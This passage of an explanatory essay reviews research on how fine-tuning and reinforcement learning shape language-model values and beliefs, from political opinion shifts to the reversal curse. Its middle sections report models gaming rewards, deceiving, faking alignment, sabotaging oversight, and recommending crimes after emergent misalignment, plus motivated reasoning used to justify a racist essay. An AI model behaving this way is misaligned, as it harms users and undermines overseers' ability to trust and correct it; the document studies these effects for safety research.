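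Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the models' values much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, although one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. They suspected that the values changed little because of the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style and seldom in values. To test this, they wrote 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides and trained the smallest Llama model to prefer one side.

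The effect depended on the method. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that penalises departures from the fine-tuned model, left support on immigration almost unchanged. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, produced a drift of 0.53 towards support when supportive answers were preferred. When opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because the fine-tuned model rarely gave such answers. A third method, which largely stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer leads by a set margin, produced a drift of 0.15.

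In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the mixture of opinions in the data at every stage. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained three pretrained models of seven or eight billion parameters on mixtures of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. They fine-tuned every model first, then trained some further with DPO, GRPO or both.

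When the models answered directly, they all exaggerated the imbalance on questions in the training data. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model sided with Democrats more than 70% of the time. The exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues counted the probabilities of all the answers, so always picking the likelier answer doesn't fully explain it. It was weakest when training ended with GRPO, and it mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions outside the training data, the models' preferences moved in the same direction but by less.

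Some methods undid a preference more easily than others. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought even extreme models back to neutral. With DPO, extreme models stayed close to where they started on a balanced mixture and needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to neutral. Some training sequences that included GRPO couldn't restore neutrality with any mixture.

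Both studies found that fine-tuning sets values readily and that DPO preserves much of a model's earlier values. Their apparent disagreement over whether preference training can create new values comes mostly from the data, since Liu's examples always set one group's answer against another's. Their results conflict more substantively on reinforcement learning, where PPO barely moved values in Bhatia's test, even with opposed answers, while GRPO gave Liu's neutral models a preference. The two algorithms use different rewards, and one study graded free text while the other counted multiple-choice answers, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

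Values can also spread through data that never mentions them. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite preferences answer 5,000 mathematics problems, then fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. Each smaller model's opinions moved towards those of the model whose answers it was trained on. The same happened with common-sense and general-knowledge questions.

### Bad code and broad misbehaviour

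In the experiments on opinions, researchers measured the same values they had trained the model to hold. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training can also change values on subjects far from the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

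*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how researchers measured the misalignment. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

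*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. A GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Earlier safety training made little difference in these fine-tuning experiments.

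Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. Unlike a written example, which carries a great deal of information about its author, a reward is a single number. They take the result as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the trained models.

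### Characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after training on bad advice, then kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. The most effective, which they call the toxic persona feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

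Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced persona features linked to emergent misalignment to web documents in an open pretraining collection. These documents were often about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on them didn't reliably produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. This may be because an answer to a user's request gives the model evidence about how the assistant behaves, as well as how villains talk.

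Nadaf tested whether the representation exists before the bad fine-tuning begins. He had an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. The main directions of this difference overlapped strongly across four unrelated topics.

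When Nadaf blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking them also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how a model could learn that behaviour without becoming more broadly misaligned. The model had already gone through instruction training, so it's unclear whether the directions came from pretraining. And in Nadaf's fine-tuning runs, insecure code led to no more misaligned answers than the same code presented as educational, unlike in the original experiment with GPT-4o.

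*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes, as a competing explanation, that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct. This damage could occur alongside the assistant's drift towards a villain, and either change alone may lead to the same answers.

### Why training reaches the general solution

A model trained on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, or it could become misaligned more generally. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who compared the narrow and general solutions on efficiency and stability and found the general one much easier to reach. This matches the toy model, where the shared tendency fits the examples while changing the parameters less. If stability here means that small parameter changes disturb a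 solution less, the finding also fits the idea that gradient descent favours solutions that occupy more of the parameter space.

Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell while they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. They looked for a run that had learned the advice better than another run and yet behaved better elsewhere. The largest such advantage was about two points out of 100, measured on 320 questions about harmful behaviour. Generally, the better a model fitted the bad advice, the more misaligned it became. They tried only a few standard schedules on one model and dataset, so a narrower solution may still exist. The toy model suggests that finding it would require different examples, such as good advice on other subjects.

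The spread is also uneven, and the model's earlier state partly predicts where it goes. Zhang and colleagues could explain 20 to 50% of the variation in scores between questions after the bad fine-tuning from the model's internal activity beforehand. The new data mattered too, since training the same model on different subjects produced different patterns.

One of their results fits the character explanation less well. They fine-tuned models on either the most downvoted or the most upvoted chemistry answers from a public question site. Both sets caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. A good chemistry answer isn't evidence of a malicious author, so some of the misalignment may instead come from forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned in safety training.

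The change can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that fine-tuning on insecure code had caused. If the first fine-tuning had built a new set of values from scratch, we'd expect undoing it to take more examples.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

In emergent misalignment experiments, researchers usually choose the bad examples on purpose. A model that learns to exploit a faulty verifier produces its own bad examples, and training rewards them. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that this kind of reward hacking had spread to wider misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and related evidence. The behaviours it lists include hiding intentions and pretending to be aligned, and some of them persisted through later safety training.

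Their explanation is that the model learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task and to satisfy the evaluator wherever it can, which would put winning approval in place of doing the work. Another possible explanation is that the model learns from its own cheating that it is the kind of system that cheats, which resembles the explanation of emergent misalignment. The two explanations predict different behaviour when no evaluator is present, because only the second gives the model a reason to misbehave in that case.

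The behaviour spreads further in some cases than in others. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Deception and sabotage are closer to cheating than praising dictators is, so the models may have generalised only to situations similar to their training.

### Giving the bad behaviour another explanation

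If the spread depends on what the examples imply about the model, changing the implication should change the spread. Inoculation prompting does this by explicitly asking for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, then leaving that instruction out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues applied it to reward hacking in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), using prompts that requested code that works only on the given tests. Across four settings, models trained this way learned less of the unwanted behaviour, with little harm to the skills they were meant to learn.

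Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested the idea on harmless habits in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and capital letters. The resulting model also answered other questions in Spanish and in capitals. But when the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals.

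They then added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Misaligned answers became much rarer, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The third dataset contained only harmless but unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues think the model still infers malice from these tastes. That would be strange, but it would explain why an instruction about malice helped.

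Their general explanation is that the instruction makes the examples less surprising. Training pushes the model less strongly towards a token when the model already gives it a high probability. If an instruction raises the probability of a bad token from 0.01 to 0.8, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.2, so there is much less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which brought out more of the bad behaviour before training also worked better as inoculations.

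The meaning of the instruction matters. If the model were only learning to misbehave after the particular words it saw in training, any words should have worked. But when Tan and colleagues used a meaningless trigger string as the instruction, it didn't prevent misalignment, and neither did a harmless instruction that closely resembled an effective one. In another experiment, they taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals. An instruction that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it. The security-course version of the insecure code probably also worked through its meaning, by giving the model an innocent reason for the flaws.

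This is another case of underdetermination, because the same bad answers fit both "the assistant is malicious" and "the assistant does what the instruction asks". When the second explanation is available, training has to change the model's usual character less. But an instruction can't make the examples harmless, and the behaviour often returns in circumstances similar to those in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning that, without an inoculation, makes models claim to be Hitler. One inoculation reduced these claims to zero under ordinary conditions, but 90% of answers made them when the inoculation prompt was present. In a related setting, inoculation lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 11% to 6%, and some harmless-looking instructions raised it again.

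*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness when the inoculation came between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers associated the bad behaviour with an invented word for a quarantined environment. A measure of misalignment was 0.21 under ordinary conditions, 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, and 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation. Even a prompt saying that the model was not in the quarantined environment often brought the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts are most effective at bringing a behaviour back when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it had during training. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that inoculation makes a behaviour less common without removing it.

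### Whether models have stable values

A model that behaves well until a prompt mentions quarantine may not have a value, in the sense of a stable tendency across situations. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models do have values. They took 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and made 23 models choose between them two at a time. To cancel any preference for the first option, they asked each question in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ², so that the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

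$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

with Φ(*z*) standing for the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* 76% of the time. Larger models fitted this formula better. They also rarely preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%.

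*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether models' answers stay the same when only the form of a question changes. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted a model's answers by more than that. A researcher who used only one format could easily mistake its effect for a cultural leaning.

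Khan and colleagues also report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* don't hold up when a model can say that it is indifferent. If a model has to choose between saving ten lives in the United States and ten in Nigeria, it may regard the two as equal, but a slight habit of picking one can look like a ranking of lives. Forced choices are therefore better evidence that a model's answers follow an order than that the model cares about the difference.

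The two results are compatible, because a model can be coherent within each format and still give different answers across formats. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the coherence Mazeika found survives translation into seven languages and rewording, but argues that deployment context reshapes a model's preferences. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several studies in which models' stated values differed from the values their choices implied. Khan also tested models that are now old, and later ones may be more consistent. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and reports a settled core of values in the advanced ones, but also concludes that no single fixed profile describes a model accurately.

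How firmly a model holds a preference also depends on how the model acquired it. Liu and colleagues took models whose answers favored Democrats after training and tried to switch those answers. The table shows how often they succeeded with models trained in two stages.

| Preference after each stage | Prompt orders the opposite answer | Researchers scale back the last round of training |
|---|---|---|
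| Neutral, then Democratic | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic, then Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Republican, then Democratic | 2% | 59% |

The models that had switched to favouring Democrats resisted the prompt best, but they were by far the easiest to switch back by weakening the latest changes to their parameters. A survey of their answers would not have distinguished them from models that had always favoured Democrats.

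## How gradient training differs from a person making up their mind

A voter who switches parties can usually say why, even if the explanation is incomplete. When fine-tuning shifts a model's answers from Republican to Democratic, it does so because the training examples changed, and the procedure doesn't require the model to consider a reason. The table lists the main differences.

| | A person making up their mind | Gradient training |
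|---|---|---|
| What prompts a change | A surprise, a question or a decision that is due | Every batch of examples |
| Who chooses the evidence | Partly the person | Developers, though in reinforcement learning the model produces the answers |
| Checking a new claim against old ones | Possible, though people often skip it | No separate step |
| What effort costs | Time and attention, so people often stop early | About the same computation for every token |
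| Trust and approval | Tied to particular people, and open to second thoughts | Patterns in the data and scores from a judge |
| Objecting | Can ask for reasons or refuse | Cannot decline an update |

### What moves the parameters

Someone who reads in a newspaper that Lyon is the capital of France will probably assume the newspaper made a mistake. In training, a claim's implausibility doesn't weaken the update. If a model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.001, the same sentence pushes it towards "Lyon" with a strength of 0.999, where the maximum is 1. An implausible claim still needs many repetitions to take hold, because the model starts so far from it.

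A person can check what they read against another source, such as an atlas. A model can't do this during pretraining, because developers choose all the text. In reinforcement learning, it has some influence over its training data because it trains on its own answers, but it still can't choose the questions or replace the verifier. However, people who choose their own evidence can also avoid whatever might prove them wrong.

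Thinking takes a person time and attention, which is why Simon expected people to satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. Pretraining uses about as much computation per token on a misprint as on a proof, and the model cannot shift computation from one to the other. (Models that reason in writing can spend more tokens on a hard question, but only when they produce the text themselves.) A student who doubts a textbook can ask for the argument or continue to disbelieve the claim. A model in pretraining outputs only predictions, and the training process updates it based on their error, regardless of what else the model represents about the claim.

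### Facts learned in one direction

A person who accepts a claim can ask what else follows from it. Training seems to leave this step out even for very simple inferences. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the training text always put the description before the name, the largest model answered 96.7% of new questions correctly if they gave the description and asked for the name, but 0.1% if they gave the name and asked for the description. When the training text put the name first, it answered 50% correctly in the trained order and none in reverse, where it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

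GPT-4 showed a milder asymmetry with real people. When asked about a celebrity's parent, it could name the parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents' names, it identified the famous child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text stated each fact in each order.

The proposed explanation is that a gradient update is "myopic". Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" lowers the error in predicting Pfeiffer after Cruise, and may add information about Cruise's mother to the model's representation of him. The loss doesn't measure how well the model predicts Cruise from Pfeiffer, so nothing pushes the model to add information about her son to its representation of her.

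People also find memorised sequences, such as the alphabet, harder to recall backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human failure as complete as GPT-3's. The comparison needs care because, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, swapping the two halves of a statement isn't always a valid inference. For example, "Hawthorne is a composer" doesn't imply that a composer is Hawthorne. The invented descriptions avoided this problem because each was meant to fit only one person.

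By 2026 researchers had several ways to reduce the reversal curse, but ordinary training still produced it. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) described an early remedy in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They trained the model on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names left intact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models given standard next-word training still scored close to zero on reversed questions, even though their training data showed many other facts in both directions, from which they could have learned that such relations are reversible.

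The researchers also tried hiding some words in a copy of each sentence and placing that copy before the full sentence, so that the model sometimes had to work out the first name from the second. This raised the score on invented celebrities to 45%. An older type of model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides reached 86%. When the researchers never hid the first name, both scores dropped to zero.

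In the repaired models, the internal state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, though they can't rule out a more complicated link that a linear probe would miss. If they are right, the repair teaches the model a second fact without making it better at inferring one from the other.

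Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got further without any reversed text. Adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data raised a billion-parameter model's success rate on reversed questions from near zero to about 50%. Their proof for a one-layer transformer relies on gradient descent's bias towards weight matrices with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be low when the rows resemble each other.

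A single couple is enough to show the idea, if we leave out the words for the relation. Let the columns stand for the name in the question and the rows for the name in the answer, with Alice first and Bob second:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & y \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left matrix stores only "Alice's husband is Bob". Its norm is 1, the smallest possible, and the entry leading from Bob to Alice, *y*, stays at zero. The right matrix must also map each name to itself. Its norm is √(3 + *y*² + 2|1 − *y*|), which is 2.24 when *y* is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when *y* is 1. With the identity sentences included, the norm is therefore smaller when the matrix stores the reverse link than when it leaves it out. The full proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which real models can only approximate.

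So the reversal curse isn't an absolute limit on models that predict the next word. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that it is also weaker for facts that belong to a larger body of knowledge. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may get "eagles are a type of bird" right because its training data also includes sentences such as "eagles have wings". This works by association, so it doesn't help with an isolated fact.

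### Whether a new fact reaches its consequences

Most consequences of a new belief depend on older beliefs. Someone who knows that Keir Starmer was born in 1962 and hears that he has become prime minister can give the prime minister's year of birth. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, tested this kind of inference in a small Llama model with a billion parameters.

| How the model got the new fact | Answer appears in the fact | Answer needs a further inference |
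|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Further training on the fact | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| The fact placed in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |

Training made the model much better at repeating the fact but didn't help it use the fact. The figures in the last column are low partly because the model often lacked the other fact it needed. PropMEND trains a second network to alter the gradient so that the model also learns the fact's consequences, and it matched the prompt's 22.4%. On a cleaner set of questions, it scored 64% for kinds of relation and people it had been trained on, but only 17.7% in the hardest test, where both were unfamiliar. Training on Slocum's planted claims did carry over to many of their consequences, but it used thousands of documents for each claim.

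Training a model on a false claim can also damage true beliefs that the claim doesn't contradict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, linked 432,562 facts from Wikipedia into a network, connecting facts that share a person, place or thing. They trained four recent open models on false versions of facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, along with several hundred ordinary questions to protect other knowledge. Then they repeated questions that the model had answered correctly before training, about true facts up to five links away. Across roughly 139,000 pairs of a changed fact and a connected one, about 36% of the answers about connected facts became wrong. An answer had to match an accepted name exactly, so some of these errors may only be differences in wording.

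The damage was worst for facts whose answers many other facts also mention. If a model compared new claims with old ones, we might expect these facts to be the safest, because so many other facts support them. Similar names didn't explain the pattern, since the correlation between name similarity and errors was only 0.05. The damage spread least in the smallest model, so greater size didn't help.

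Training doesn't add each claim in isolation. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied when new learning builds on old knowledge. They gave each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. Without mentioning continents, they fine-tuned models on a fictional rule that assigned the crab to Paris and the zebra to Tokyo. Then they asked about cities missing from the training examples, such as Munich. The study covered 70 such relations and 11 models.

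Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but some relations carried over to new cases much better than others. The best predictor of success on new cases was how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer (here, the continent) from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. Within each model, the correlation between the two was between 0.87 and 0.92. It remained at 0.70 or above after controlling for how well the model could recall the original facts, how common the names were in pretraining text, and the size of each relation.

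A person who knows the continent of every city on the list could notice the pattern and deliberately apply it to Munich. The models could know the continents and still fail to extend the pattern if they stored that knowledge in a form the new training couldn't easily use. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't change how a model stored a relation and then repeat the test. But it suggests that old knowledge affects new learning through shared internal states, which can spread a valid pattern to Munich or an error to an unrelated fact about Paris without a step that checks whether the beliefs agree.

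### Reasoning towards a rewarded answer

People do have such a step, but they don't always use it honestly. In motivated reasoning, a person stresses the reasons for a conclusion they want to reach and plays down the reasons against it. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) takes this definition from the psychologist Ziva Kunda and reports something similar in a language model.

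Researchers trained versions of Llama 3 8B to reason in writing before answering. They rewarded one version for complying with harmful requests. Four others gave advice on everyday choices, and each was rewarded for always recommending a different type of option: the safe one, the risky one, the immediate payoff or the later one. Over ten rounds, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each question and trained the model towards the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest-scoring one. In the tests, they added written principles that favoured the opposite of the behaviour they had rewarded.

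As training went on, the models followed these principles less and increasingly bent them to fit the rewarded answer. For instance, a model that favoured immediate payoffs argued that the user might not need the item in a year. Another justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would anger people and so help fight racism. A separate language model rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far the reasoning worked towards a fixed conclusion. One of the researchers also rated a sample of 50, matching the model's score exactly 27 times and coming within one point 46 times.

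In the advice tasks, the prompt had the model state what it thought was right before going through the principles, which invites justification after the fact. Under stricter instructions, the models complied more, but their reasoning still usually became more motivated with training. The researchers ran each experiment only once, on one small model that is now old.

The Llama models resemble people most closely in the text they write. When a person wants to reach a certain conclusion, the wish comes from something they care about, such as their pride or their savings, and influences them as they think. The models may have had no such wish. Training had made one kind of answer more probable, but the prompt required them to discuss principles that opposed it, and twisting the principles let them give that answer while still discussing them. Training made the whole response more probable when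 it scored well, so it could reinforce even poor reasoning if that reasoning led to a rewarded answer. A model's own reasoning can therefore influence what training reinforces.

### Evolution and a lifetime of learning

Gradient descent changes one network again and again in response to its own errors, as experience changes one brain. People who argue that stand-ins become values often compare training to natural selection, which works differently. Natural selection changes which genomes are common over many generations, and it never adjusts a particular brain after a particular mistake.

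Quintin Pope argues for the second comparison in an interview on the podcast AXRP. He holds that most human cognition comes from learning to predict sensory input, directed by a smaller amount of learning from reward. Language models similarly learn mostly by predicting text, followed by a little reinforcement learning. In his view, the genome gives the cortex a starting structure that, like a network's settings before training, contains little information about behaviour. He concludes that the best way to give an AI human values is to reproduce the process that forms them in people. Similarly, a painter who copies a picture by painting it may match the texture of the brushstrokes without having thought about texture, whereas a photograph captures only what the camera records.

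Similar learning processes can still produce very different values if the rewards differ. Pope accepts that the genome specifies some behaviour directly, and the mechanisms behind hunger and pain are also inherited. A child with the same cortex but no sense of pain would probably grow up with different priorities. If evolution set the rewards that guide a lifetime of learning, its closest counterpart in AI is the developers, who choose the data and the verifier and keep the training methods that work. The evolutionary comparison then still applies, but to the developers' choices rather than to gradient training.

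A child acts from the start and sees what happens, while a model in pretraining predicts text that people wrote. The model also takes in far more language than a person does. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day for 20 years would hear about 220 million, while DeepSeek's mathematics model trained on 500 billion tokens in one stage. Developers normally fix a model's parameters when training ends, whereas a person keeps learning while they act. Neuroscientists don't know whether the brain computes anything like a gradient for each connection.

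These objections limit the comparison with a person making up their mind, but they don't justify returning to the simple comparison with evolution. Evolution shows that a process can favour one outcome and produce creatures that want another. But it is weak evidence about how often gradient descent will do the same, because gradient descent can correct a network's behaviour directly, which evolution can't do with a brain.

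### Values learned from other people

Lifetime learning may depend less on private rewards than Pope's description suggests. On one speculative account, human values are mostly concepts that people pick up through language and culture. Inborn rewards strongly motivate people to seek food, warmth and safety, but provide little guidance once people have these. People then rely on ideas of a good life that they have heard others describe and seen others praise. This would explain why people can change their values after a conversation or a move to another country, even though their inborn drives stay the same.

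A related argument holds that planning is a collection of habits that people copy, and that it looks purposeful because cultures kept the habits that worked. Many school leavers apply to university because it is the usual next step, without having worked out that a degree serves their goals. Someone may order a cake a week before they want to eat it. A reward that arrives a week later only weakly reinforces the behaviour, so they probably learned from others that this is how to get a cake.

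People may copy others so readily because they want approval. The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that people have an inborn drive for it, and that even imagining the approval of someone they admire can be rewarding. Such a drive would let a society teach almost any behaviour, including some that no other inborn reward supports.

If these accounts are right, pretraining on human text is more like growing up than the evolutionary comparison implies, because models and children both absorb values from other people's words. This would also fit the finding that fine-tuning can shift a model towards a character it learned in pretraining. But the accounts rest largely on introspection and on broad claims about the brain. They also don't easily explain why some people adopt a goal that everyone around them rejects, unless a distant or imagined audience supplies the approval.

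Trust and approval work differently in training than they do between people. A patient who trusts a doctor can ask for her reasons and find another doctor after a bad mistake. Krasheninnikov's model relied on a meaningless tag only because this had helped it predict other text. Approval reaches a model as a score, usually without an explanation, and the model can't choose whose approval counts.

### Reasoning at the time of answering

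Much of the comparison so far has been between a person's conscious thinking and changes to a network's parameters, which may be the wrong match. Pope similarly argues that people who introspect observe the activity of a brain that has already learned a great deal, but can't observe the learning process that shaped it. A person weighing a decision is more like a trained model working through a question than like gradient descent.

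Trained models can draw many conclusions from text in a prompt that they fail to draw after training on the same text. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash all the sentences about invented celebrities from the reversal experiment in its prompt. The model answered the reversed questions almost perfectly, but it scored near zero when it was fine-tuned on the same sentences instead. It was also much better at syllogisms, such as concluding from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" that all troff are yomp, when the premises were in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them.

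The likely reason is that a model can read both premises together when they are in its prompt. In training, each document contributes its own prediction errors, so the model can combine premises from separate documents only through its parameters. The prompt's advantage was smaller for reversing nonsense comparisons, and it almost disappeared for questions about a category when the text stated only which larger category it belonged to. Long prompts also caused interference, so for the largest datasets the prompt included only an eighth of the documents.

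A model that reasons in writing can also propose an answer, notice an objection and change the answer before it finishes. Someone else's objection can also lead a model to change its answer, as when Slocum's models gave up claims that came from their instructions. But models in Yang's tests also abandoned correct answers when users merely objected, so a change of answer isn't always the result of weighing reasons. To test whether a model is weighing reasons, a researcher could present sound and unsound objections in equally confident language. If it is, it should give way much more often to the sound ones.

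Howe and Carroll's results suggest that earlier training can determine which reasons a model finds and how it treats them. This is partly true of people too, since they deliberate with habits they never chose. But a person can remember their conclusion the next day, while a model starts the next conversation from its old position unless the developer stores the new conclusion and supplies it again.

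Later training can make the conclusion last. Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences and to draw inferences by linking each document with the rest of the dataset, then added this text to the training data. The fine-tuned model did about as well on the reversed celebrity questions as the model with everything in its prompt, and it did better on some other tests. Because the extra computation worked out the consequences before training, the model no longer had to work them out each time it answered.

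This is perhaps the closest training comes to a person thinking over what they have read and remembering the result. But a developer still decides which inferences to keep, and gradient descent will fit invalid inferences as readily as valid ones.
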